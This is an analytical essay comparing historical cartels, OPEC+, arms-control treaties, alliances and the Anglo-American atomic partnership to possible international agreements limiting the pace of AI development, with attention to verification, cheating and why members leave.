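Secret cheating, which Stigler thought was the main threat to a cartel, ended only three of the 50 cartel episodes in Levenstein and Suslow's detailed case studies of 19 industries. Entry by outsiders and disputes over how to share the gains each ended far more. This evidence probably understates the danger of cheating, because cartels that could not control it may have collapsed too early to leave records.

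New competitors can destroy a cartel quickly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the European and Japanese firms that had fixed the price ended their cartel the following year. Quarrels among members can be just as damaging. A cartel of wax producers failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg in February 2005, and one member, Shell, confessed to the European Commission in March in the hope of leniency.

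The authorities helped end 66 of the 81 prosecuted cartels. In 17 of these cases, a member applied for amnesty, which Levenstein and Suslow argued is largely an economic decision. For example, the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, under pressure from the vitamins investigation, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, a feed additive. That cartel had little effect by then because Monsanto, a growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention another cartel, in methylglucamine, where it and one other firm controlled the whole market.

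How long a cartel lasted was strongly linked to how it handled breaches. A third of the 81 cartels had a compensation scheme. In the citric acid cartel, for example, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from a member that had sold less. For cartels with such schemes, the yearly risk of ending for reasons other than an investigation was about a seventh of the risk for other cartels. Retaliating against cheats was associated with about four times the risk, although this may be because cartels already in trouble were more likely to retaliate. The evidence on compensation is mixed. Jun Zhou studied 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission and found a significant link between duration and the practice of exchanging sales figures and compensating members only after correcting for which cartels chose the practice.

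Lasting cartels therefore don't seem to rely on the threat of permanent breakdown that sustains cooperation in the simplest repeated game. The theory's prediction that cooperation depends on patience has better support. American cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Among the international cartels, market interest rates made no difference, but a cartel was over three times as likely to end if one member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Similarly, an agreed slowdown in AI development could cut the revenue of developers with large fixed commitments for computing power, making them too desperate to keep to the agreement.

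### The railway cartel

In 1879, railways carrying grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee. It was legal, but its members could not rely on a court to enforce it. The committee assigned each railway a share of the traffic and collected weekly figures on shipments. A railway could see that it was losing traffic, but not whether the cause was a rival's secret discount or bad luck.

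The Joint Executive Committee, a railway cartel, went through repeated price wars and recoveries. Porter's *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railways had switched between cooperation and competition, and Levenstein and Suslow considered the evidence for such switches fairly conclusive. The cause of the wars is less clear. Ellison's *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory that members fight because they cannot distinguish cheating from weak demand. Mariuzzo and Walsh's *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (2009) traced the unstable periods to unexpected shocks in commodity markets.

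Some of the railway cartel's price cuts were changes to its official rates, not price wars. In winter, ice closed the Great Lakes to the ships that competed with the railways. The working paper *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that the number of weeks until the lakes reopened helped to explain when the cartel lowered its official rates. One explanation is that, as spring approached, each railway had less future profit to lose by cheating, so the cartel had to lower its rates to make cheating less tempting. If developers thought that a decisive breakthrough was near, an AI agreement might similarly have to loosen its limits to keep its members, just when the limits mattered most.

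Northern railway pools generally lasted two to five years before entry or secret cheating ended them. Southern pools did better, and one historian thinks this was because the southern railways were too weak to survive long price wars. These wars did not leave one railway in control in either region. Instead, the government passed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which banned pooling but also required railways to publish their rates and charge them, making secret discounts illegal. Some historians think that the railways' failure to keep their own agreements helped bring about the commission that enforced the Act.

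### OPEC

Levenstein and Suslow left the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) out of their samples because governments want more than profit and can enforce agreements in ways that companies can't. OPEC is therefore a poor guide to how long a private cartel lasts, but a better comparison for an agreement between states.

OPEC introduced formal production quotas in 1982. Members have often exceeded them, even though outsiders can estimate a country's output from tanker movements and other trade data. Saudi Arabia cut its own output to make up for the others' overproduction, but stopped in 1985. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and by the end of that year the members had agreed on new quotas. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia and Russia, which by then cooperated in a larger group called OPEC+, started another price war. It ended in April with an agreement on record cuts.

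OPEC+ has found it harder to settle members' shares than output. Each member's quota is based on an estimate of its production capacity (Al-Monitor, *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*, 2026), so every member wants a high estimate. The first review of all members' capacity was supposed to help set quotas for 2027. But Iraq disputed its figure of 4.9 million barrels a day and warned that it might leave, Kazakhstan also objected (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026), and OPEC+ put off the decision.

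The United Arab Emirates had already left in May 2026. By September it was producing 3.917 million barrels a day, about 14 per cent more than its quota would have allowed, according to EconoTimes' *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (2026). The state oil company disputed this but gave no figures of its own.

The UAE's exit did not set off an open race among the remaining members. Three months later, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the alliance as surprisingly capable of acting. However, its members have not needed much restraint in 2026. When seven core producers kept their quotas unchanged for December, war was disrupting oil exports and the price was above $117 a barrel, according to The National's *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (2026). Restraint will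 be harder when every member can sell as much as it likes.

### Cartels with legal protection

Shipping lines began forming cartels called conferences in the 1870s. Governments tolerated them or exempted them from antitrust law for much of the following century, and the three conferences in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies lasted 50 to 54 years. Conferences commonly set freight rates and divided up sailings or cargo, and some used inspectors to look for secret discounts. Conferences also gave rebates to customers who used only member lines, which made it harder for newcomers to find cargo.

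Besides relying on the law to keep outsiders away, the conferences sometimes started price wars. The economist Fiona Scott Morton studied 47 attempts to enter their routes and found that members made room for some newcomers and fought others on price. A typical war lasted about three months and halved prices to the ports the newcomer served. After the European Union withdrew its exemption for conferences in 2008, shipping lines relied more on alliances in which they share ships but set their own prices.

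The coffee trade shows that outside enforcement can help a cartel last much longer. Coffee producers made three agreements between 1957 and 1959, of which two lasted one year each and the other lasted three. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also included the main importing countries, which helped police export quotas by checking certificates of origin. With interruptions, the quotas lasted until 1989, when members could not agree on how to divide them. Prices then fell by about half within months. Producers tried again in the 1990s without the importers and gave up in the early 2000s.

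Protection does not guarantee that a cartel will last, though. The interwar international cartels were mostly legal outside the United States, and those that ended before the Second World War lasted only 3.7 years on average. Coffee producers benefited because their customers' governments could turn away coffee sold outside the agreement. Governments that control the supply of advanced chips might similarly be able to withhold them from an AI developer that broke a limit on the speed of development.

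### How far the comparison with AI holds

Members of 79 per cent of the 81 prosecuted cartels exchanged sales information to monitor one another. Research speed is much harder to measure than sales, as METR's wide range for Anthropic showed. Chips are the closest equivalent to barrels of oil, but a limit based on chips could cause a quarrel over capacity like OPEC's. If a developer's share of permitted training depended on how many chips it owned, each developer would have a reason to buy more before the next negotiation.

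Compensation would also be harder. A citric acid producer could make up for selling too much by buying from a rival, but a developer cannot hand back three months of research. It could pause its research until the others caught up, or let them use its better model. Either would reduce its gain from cheating, but a developer that had just broken its promise might refuse.

The difference in motive favours AI agreements. A member of an ordinary cartel gains from scarcity but would gain more if the others kept prices high while it sold all it could. A developer that slows down may also reduce a danger to itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if developers consider that danger large enough, each may hold back even if its rival races, which no ordinary price-fixer would do. If they consider it small, an agreement on speed is an ordinary cartel that is difficult to monitor.

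Outsiders are a bigger threat to an AI agreement than to most cartels. Price-fixers often have years before high prices attract newcomers, but an agreement among American companies would start with Chinese rivals only a few months behind. An outsider may also do more harm. The United Arab Emirates' extra barrels lower the oil price somewhat, but other members still gain by holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an outsider that raced ahead could undo the safety that members had gained by holding back, although in Gan's, restraint by some developers still helps a little. The main safeguard is the high cost of frontier training, and the United States could also slow foreign developers by restricting chip exports.

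Industries have also had many chances to form new cartels after earlier ones failed. Copper producers started five cartels between 1888 and 1968. After about a decade of failed attempts, Swedish brewers formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and in 1906 they started one that lasted fifty years. AI developers may not have decades to learn, and a long breakdown could take them so far past Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold that a second agreement would not hold.

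A single breach need not do permanent damage today, because a developer that fell a few months behind a cheating rival could probably catch up, as Google did in 2026. That would change if being ahead began to help a developer widen its lead. Technological change was decisive in ending four of the 54 cartels in one historical sample (rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate), and an agreement to limit AI research would cover an industry whose main business is developing new technology.

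Another difference is the law, which could either weaken or strengthen an agreement among AI companies. Companies that secretly agreed on a pace of development could face prosecution, and any member that wanted to leave might seek amnesty by confessing. The antitrust waiver that Anthropic has proposed would remove that risk and let companies use open inspections and written penalties. The waiver might help less than the prosecution figures suggest, because Levenstein and Suslow found that the stronger American amnesty policy had no significant effect on how often cartels broke up.

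Some failed cartels have led to consolidation instead of renewed competition. Canadian oil companies consolidated after they could not keep prices up by agreement, and historians have given a similar explanation for the American trusts of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Merger law would make it harder for leading AI companies to do the same, unless a government wanted them to combine.

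## How limits on weapons have broken down

States can openly agree to limit their weapons without being prosecuted for conspiracy, but like cartel members, they have no court to enforce the agreement. Such agreements are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counted about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on the defeated. That is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

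The best-known arms agreements have lasted well compared with cartels. Of the six main treaties discussed here, the shortest-lived was in force for 13 years. But people tend to remember the agreements that lasted, so a wider sample is a better guide. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases since the First World War and finds that limits on national forces were more likely to fail when the parties were rival great powers.

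### Inspection and exposure

Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to have fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that this could not be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to be believed can let inspectors in. They argued that inspections can also reveal information that would help a rival attack, since a visit that shows a base has no forbidden missiles also shows how to attack the base.

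In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A tries to catch it. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. With a discount factor δ, A can induce B to keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the reward B risks losing, weighted by the chance that A finds out. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. The faster B can arm, the better A's monitoring has to be.

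Monitoring also has an upper limit. If inspection reveals too much about B's defences, A would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. No agreement is possible when A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow. If inspection revealed only violations, some deal would always be possible, however quickly B could arm.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

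The theory is better at explaining why states sign so few agreements than why the ones they sign end. Vaynman's book adds that a state that is sure its rival will cheat signs nothing, but political upheaval in the rival state may make a deal worth the risk, provided monitoring is thorough.

### Shifts in power

A bargain can also fail when neither side has any secrets. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considered two states that share something worth 1 a year. Either can start a war, which destroys a fraction d of the value for good and gives the winner the rest. One state is rising, and its chance of winning will increase by Δ next year. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. If both states are very patient, the declining state attacks now when

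Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a fifth of the value, an increase of more than 0.25 in the rising state's chance of winning is enough to make the declining state attack. Suppose that chance will go from 0.4 to 0.7. The declining state can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 a year, if it fights now. If it waits, the rising state can demand 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, which leaves 0.44. If the chance rose only to 0.6, waiting would leave the declining state 0.52, and it would not attack.

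The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because the rising state can make large concessions until it grows stronger. With a discount factor of 0.95, fighting now is worth 9.60 to the declining state. If the whole shift from 0.4 to 0.7 takes one year, the declining state can get at most 9.36 by waiting, even if it keeps everything for that year. If the shift takes two years in equal steps, it can get 9.89, so the peace holds. A patient state cares less about a year or two of concessions, so patience makes peace harder to keep, whereas it helps hold a cartel together.

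Powell's reasoning about war also applies to a state deciding whether to leave a treaty and rearm. A limit on weapons can prevent a dangerous shift in power only if it covers whatever is causing the shift.

### Warships between the wars

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, five powers limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty had no inspectors and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard and couldn't be hidden.

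The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Coe and Vaynman found that civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so only inspections could have verified a limit. Britain refused inspections partly because it did not want France to find out that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

The treaty also set no limit on submarines or on the number of cruisers, though it capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons. The navies put much of their effort into building cruisers up to that size. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept the new limits.

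The Washington Naval Treaty ended because Japan withdrew, not because some Japanese cruisers were heavier than it allowed. Many Japanese naval officers resented a ratio that fixed their fleet at three fifths of the American one, and they gained influence as Japanese politics became more militarist. Japan gave formal notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit for new battleships to 45,000 tons.

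The result was an open race, but it started late. The great powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade, while still building other weapons.

### American and Russian missiles

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on nuclear missiles, but the negotiations failed. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos. That agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile.

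The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in May 1972, allowed each side only two missile defence sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one. The aim was to keep both sides vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike first. But governments also sign limits to hold back a rival. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought advantage over the Soviet Union in these talks, among other aims.

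The ABM Treaty survived a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States ended the treaty by giving six months' notice in December 2001 so that it could build defences against states such as North Korea. Russia abandoned another treaty, START II, in response. But the two countries had already signed a looser agreement that limited each to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads and had no inspections of its own.

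Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own secret sites. Negotiators settled on continuous monitoring at one factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987 and destroyed 2,692 missiles.

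American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the late 2000s. The United States publicly accused Russia of cheating in 2014, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Both Russia and the United States have since resumed work on missiles of the range the treaty covered.

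NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to keep agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the accusation and the exit support this argument. If it is right, detection alone does not deter cheating. The cartel models assume that the others retaliate as soon as they notice cheating, but a government may have reasons not to.

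The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. It was due to expire in February 2021, but the two governments extended it for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on talks about weapons the treaty did not cover. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but promised to stay within its numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

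### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

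The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for years. This did not give it dominance, since both it and the United States still had nuclear weapons, but it shows how long a state can hide a programme that looks like ordinary civilian research. Governments negotiated for years over adding inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

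The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up best. It came into force in 1970 and recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a vague promise of disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries had it. The four beyond the original five were India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

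Several things helped the treaty last. Plants that make nuclear fuel for bombs are large, slow and few, so inspectors can watch them without touring military bases. Many countries could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. And the most powerful members had a strong interest in keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance.

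The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear powers small, but it did not stop them from building more weapons. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the Soviet stockpile more than tripled between then and its peak in 1986. A similar treaty for AI could keep the number of frontier developers small while they raced one another as fast as before.

| Treaty | In force | How the limit ended | What followed |
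|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan gave notice | An open race in battleships |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States gave notice | Looser limits on warheads and new missile defences |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating | A gradual race in the banned missiles |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired | No binding limit; too early to judge |
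| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Still in force | A secret Soviet programme until the early 1990s |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Still in force | A small, fairly stable group of holders |

None of the six cases led to one side's dominance. When a limit ended, the parties had usually announced their withdrawal or let the treaty expire, which gave the others time to prepare. This record is reassuring only if a rival would need years to turn an early start into a decisive lead.

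### American and Chinese talks on AI

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on the dangers of AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (Wu, *China and the US agree*, Associated Press, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

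Within about a week of announcing the White House Accord with American companies, the president had dismissed going further, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October.

Trump's officials kept the talks going. On 11 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped the US and China would exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. The next day Bessent said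 the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these agreements slows development. A hotline helps governments avoid misreading an accident, and a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is nearly impossible to check from outside. But hotlines can come before limits, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* describes the crisis as the first impetus for real nuclear arms control. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer, but the first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years.

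A limit on the pace of AI would also raise the problem that Japan had with its naval ratio. If the United States and China slowed down equally, China's developers would stay months behind, and Chinese leaders might accept that only for a time or in exchange for something else. Chips are an obvious candidate, but the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

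### Where the comparison holds

AI is most like weapons in how limits on it could be verified. Very large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so states could probably verify limits on them without inspectors. Algorithms are more like the aircraft industry of the 1920s, because the same work serves civilian and military purposes. If the naval precedent is a guide, a limit on data centres alone would push developers towards whatever it didn't cover, such as better methods.

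Inspection would also expose secrets. An inspector who could confirm how a developer trained a model might learn how to copy it. The same visit would show a rival state where to strike if it chose sabotage. One possible solution, based on the INF sensor, is a device that reveals only the agreed information. The security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips would do a similar job. Coe and Vaynman's other suggestion, an outside monitor that reports only whether each side is complying, depends on each side believing that the other has not infiltrated it.

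The comparison is weaker on ownership, because the governments that signed the naval treaty owned their navies, whereas an American president would have to impose a limit on private companies that might challenge it in court. Private ownership could make inspection less dangerous, though. Coe and Vaynman expected civilian sites in open societies to be easier to inspect because they hold fewer military secrets. But inspections would still put commercial secrets at risk, and protecting those was one reason the United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories in 2001.

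Unlike battleships, AI also has commercial uses in peacetime. Limiting warships saved the great powers money, which partly made up for their loss of freedom, but limiting AI would reduce each country's economic growth as well as its freedom. Coe and Vaynman pointed out that the interwar powers could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles, military and civilian, without inspectors. But no country was likely to give up cars and lorries to limit tanks. A cap on all advanced chips would similarly be easier to verify than a cap on military chips alone, but it would restrict civilian uses too.

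The largest difference between AI and earlier weapons is how fast AI improves. American and Soviet negotiators needed 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972, to reach their first limits on missiles. METR found in 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate held, it would grow more than 300-fold in 30 months, and limits agreed at the start of such talks would be obsolete before anyone signed them. Negotiators could instead write limits that adjust automatically, or agree on a short pause first if each side could check that the other had stopped.

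## Joint projects and alliances, and why partners leave

Rivals that cannot agree on how fast each may develop AI might find it easier to develop it together. Partners in a joint project know a good deal about each other's work because they do it together. But a partner may leave with what it has learned, and countries or companies outside the project may continue developing AI.

### When a coalition is stable

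A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) applies both tests to a cartel that includes only some of an industry's firms. The members choose the price that maximises their joint profit, and the outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. An outsider always earns more than a member, because it gets the higher price without cutting its output.

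A cartel can still last in a small industry, because a firm that leaves causes the price to fall, and this can cost the firm more than it gains by leaving. In one example, customers buy a total of n(1 − p) units from n firms at price p, and each firm pays q²/2 to make q units. With five firms, the profits are as follows.

| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
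| 0 | – | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.149 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.167 | – |

In an industry of five firms, a cartel of three is stable. A member that left would see its profit fall from 0.137 to 0.136, and an outsider that joined would see its profit fall from 0.151 to 0.149. A cartel of all five would earn the most, but any member could raise its profit from 0.167 to 0.177 by leaving. With these costs and this demand, three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms, so in a large industry the stable cartel includes only a small share of the firms.

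This reasoning assumes that a firm thinking of leaving expects everyone else to stay. Suppose one firm leaves the cartel of five. The remaining four each earn 0.149, and one of them could get 0.151 by leaving too. If it does, the cartel shrinks to three, and the first firm to leave ends up with 0.151, less than the 0.167 it earned as a member. A coalition of everyone can therefore last if each member believes that its own exit would lead others to leave.

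An agreement to slow down AI has the same weakness as a cartel, because outsiders share in the greater safety and also advance faster than the members. A joint project can do better if it reserves some benefits, such as access to its best models, for members.

### Free-riding and the fears of allies

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed that allies tend to buy too little defence, and that larger allies tend to pay a disproportionate share, because deterring a common enemy protects every ally, whoever pays for it. Suppose each unit of defence costs 4. An extra unit is worth 10 minus the number of existing units to a large country, Big Atlantis, and 8 minus that number to its small ally, Little Atlantis. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy six units and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys six, and Little Atlantis buys none because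 a seventh unit would be worth only 2 to it. That unit would also be worth 4 to Big Atlantis, so its combined value would exceed its cost, but neither country gains by buying it alone.

In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest of the 14 NATO members compared, spent 1.7 per cent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between size and share spent was 0.49. Portugal was an exception, as the second smallest member but one that spent 7.7 per cent. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its forces in Angola as an example of military spending for a purely national goal. They drew the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust one another may have larger forces, because each member also arms for its own reasons.

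For AI, this suggests that members will pay much more readily for computing power that gives them access, profits or influence than for safety research that helps everyone. If the largest member pays for most of the safety work, it may come to see its partners as a burden.

Allies also fear both abandonment, when a partner fails to help, and entrapment, when a partner drags them into a conflict over interests they don't share (Snyder, *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, 1984). A country that supports its ally more firmly is less likely to lose it but more likely to be dragged into its conflicts. Before 1914, France strengthened its alliance with Russia by promising more, and its ties with Britain by getting Britain to promise more. Snyder attributed the difference to bargaining power, since France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, while Britain needed France more than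 France needed Britain.

A small partner in a joint AI project could fear that the strongest partner will finish the work without it. It could also fear sabotage by a rival state that objects to the project, even though the small partner has little say over what the project does. The more closely it ties itself to the project to avoid being left out, the more it risks reprisals.

### How often allies keep their promises

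Earlier studies had suggested that allies honoured only about a quarter of their commitments in wartime. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, looked at what each treaty required and found that alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time. The terms matter because some allies promise only to stay neutral, and they keep that promise by staying out of the war.

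*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) uses updated data and is somewhat less favourable. It estimated that over two centuries, when a war triggered an alliance's obligations, allies fulfilled them about two-thirds of the time and violated them about one-third. Reliability was lower after 1945, particularly for alliances with several members, but a few closely related cases account for this. Both studies may understate how reliable allies are, because an enemy is more likely to attack when it doubts that the allies will stand together.

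American alliances since the Second World War have lasted more than 40 years on average, while alliances that other states formed between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than 10, according to figures the think tank Defense Priorities took from a book by the political scientist Brian Blankenship. An alliance with one dominant member can evidently last, at least when that member wants to stay and the others have no good substitute for it.

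Partners who do leave early have often changed since they signed. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) links the early breaking or renegotiation of alliances to changes in a member's power, political system or other alliances. Leeds, Mattes and a colleague studied two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that undemocratic states tended to break alliances early after a change in the groups that supported their leaders, but that such changes had no similar effect in democracies.

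Reputation gives governments a reason to stay in an alliance. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012) reports that states with a record of keeping agreements were more likely to be members of later alliances. Concern for reputation would do little to restrain a country that expected its AI to make allies unnecessary.

### Britain and the American bomb

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in planning an atomic bomb. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and passed its findings to the Americans. That autumn President Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or conduct it jointly. British officials responded coolly, partly because they doubted American security. Within a year the American project had far outgrown Britain's, and the Americans had less to gain from sharing. In January 1943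 they cut off most of the exchange of information.

Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore the partnership, and they signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. A committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the collaboration. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would have after the war. British scientists then joined the work at Los Alamos and other American sites, and in July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

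The two leaders had also agreed in September 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war. But these understandings were secret, and Congress had never approved them. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the 1944 document. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country. Most of the legislators who voted for it did not know about the promises to Britain.

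In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. A year later Britain gave up its veto over American use of the bomb, and much of its claim to uranium the two countries had bought together, in exchange for limited technical information. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, helped by detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission. British and American officials were discussing a new partnership when Fuchs confessed to spying in early 1950, and the talks collapsed.

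Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958, after Congress had changed the law, Britain and the United States agreed to share weapon designs again. Their partnership had broken down less than three years after the Quebec Agreement, and restoring it took another twelve years.

Belfield writes that Britain and Canada mainly gave research and some scientists to an American project. This fairly describes who had control but omits Britain's formal rights. Those rights stopped mattering once the United States no longer needed British help, as the logic of shifting power would predict. Britain became a desirable partner again largely because it had shown it could build the weapons alone. Shutting Britain out therefore gave the United States sole control only briefly, and Britain used some of what it had learned to become another nuclear power.

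### Intelsat

The United States also led in communications satellites in the early 1960s, but chose to share control of them. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American officials wanted a success in the space race and a network that would reach developing countries. They expected that if they did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat.

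Votes depended on use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent however many countries joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

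The allies accepted these terms because they had few alternatives. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, and from 1965 American policy barred the launch of competing communications satellites from the United States. The rival system that the Soviet Union set up in 1971 stayed small.

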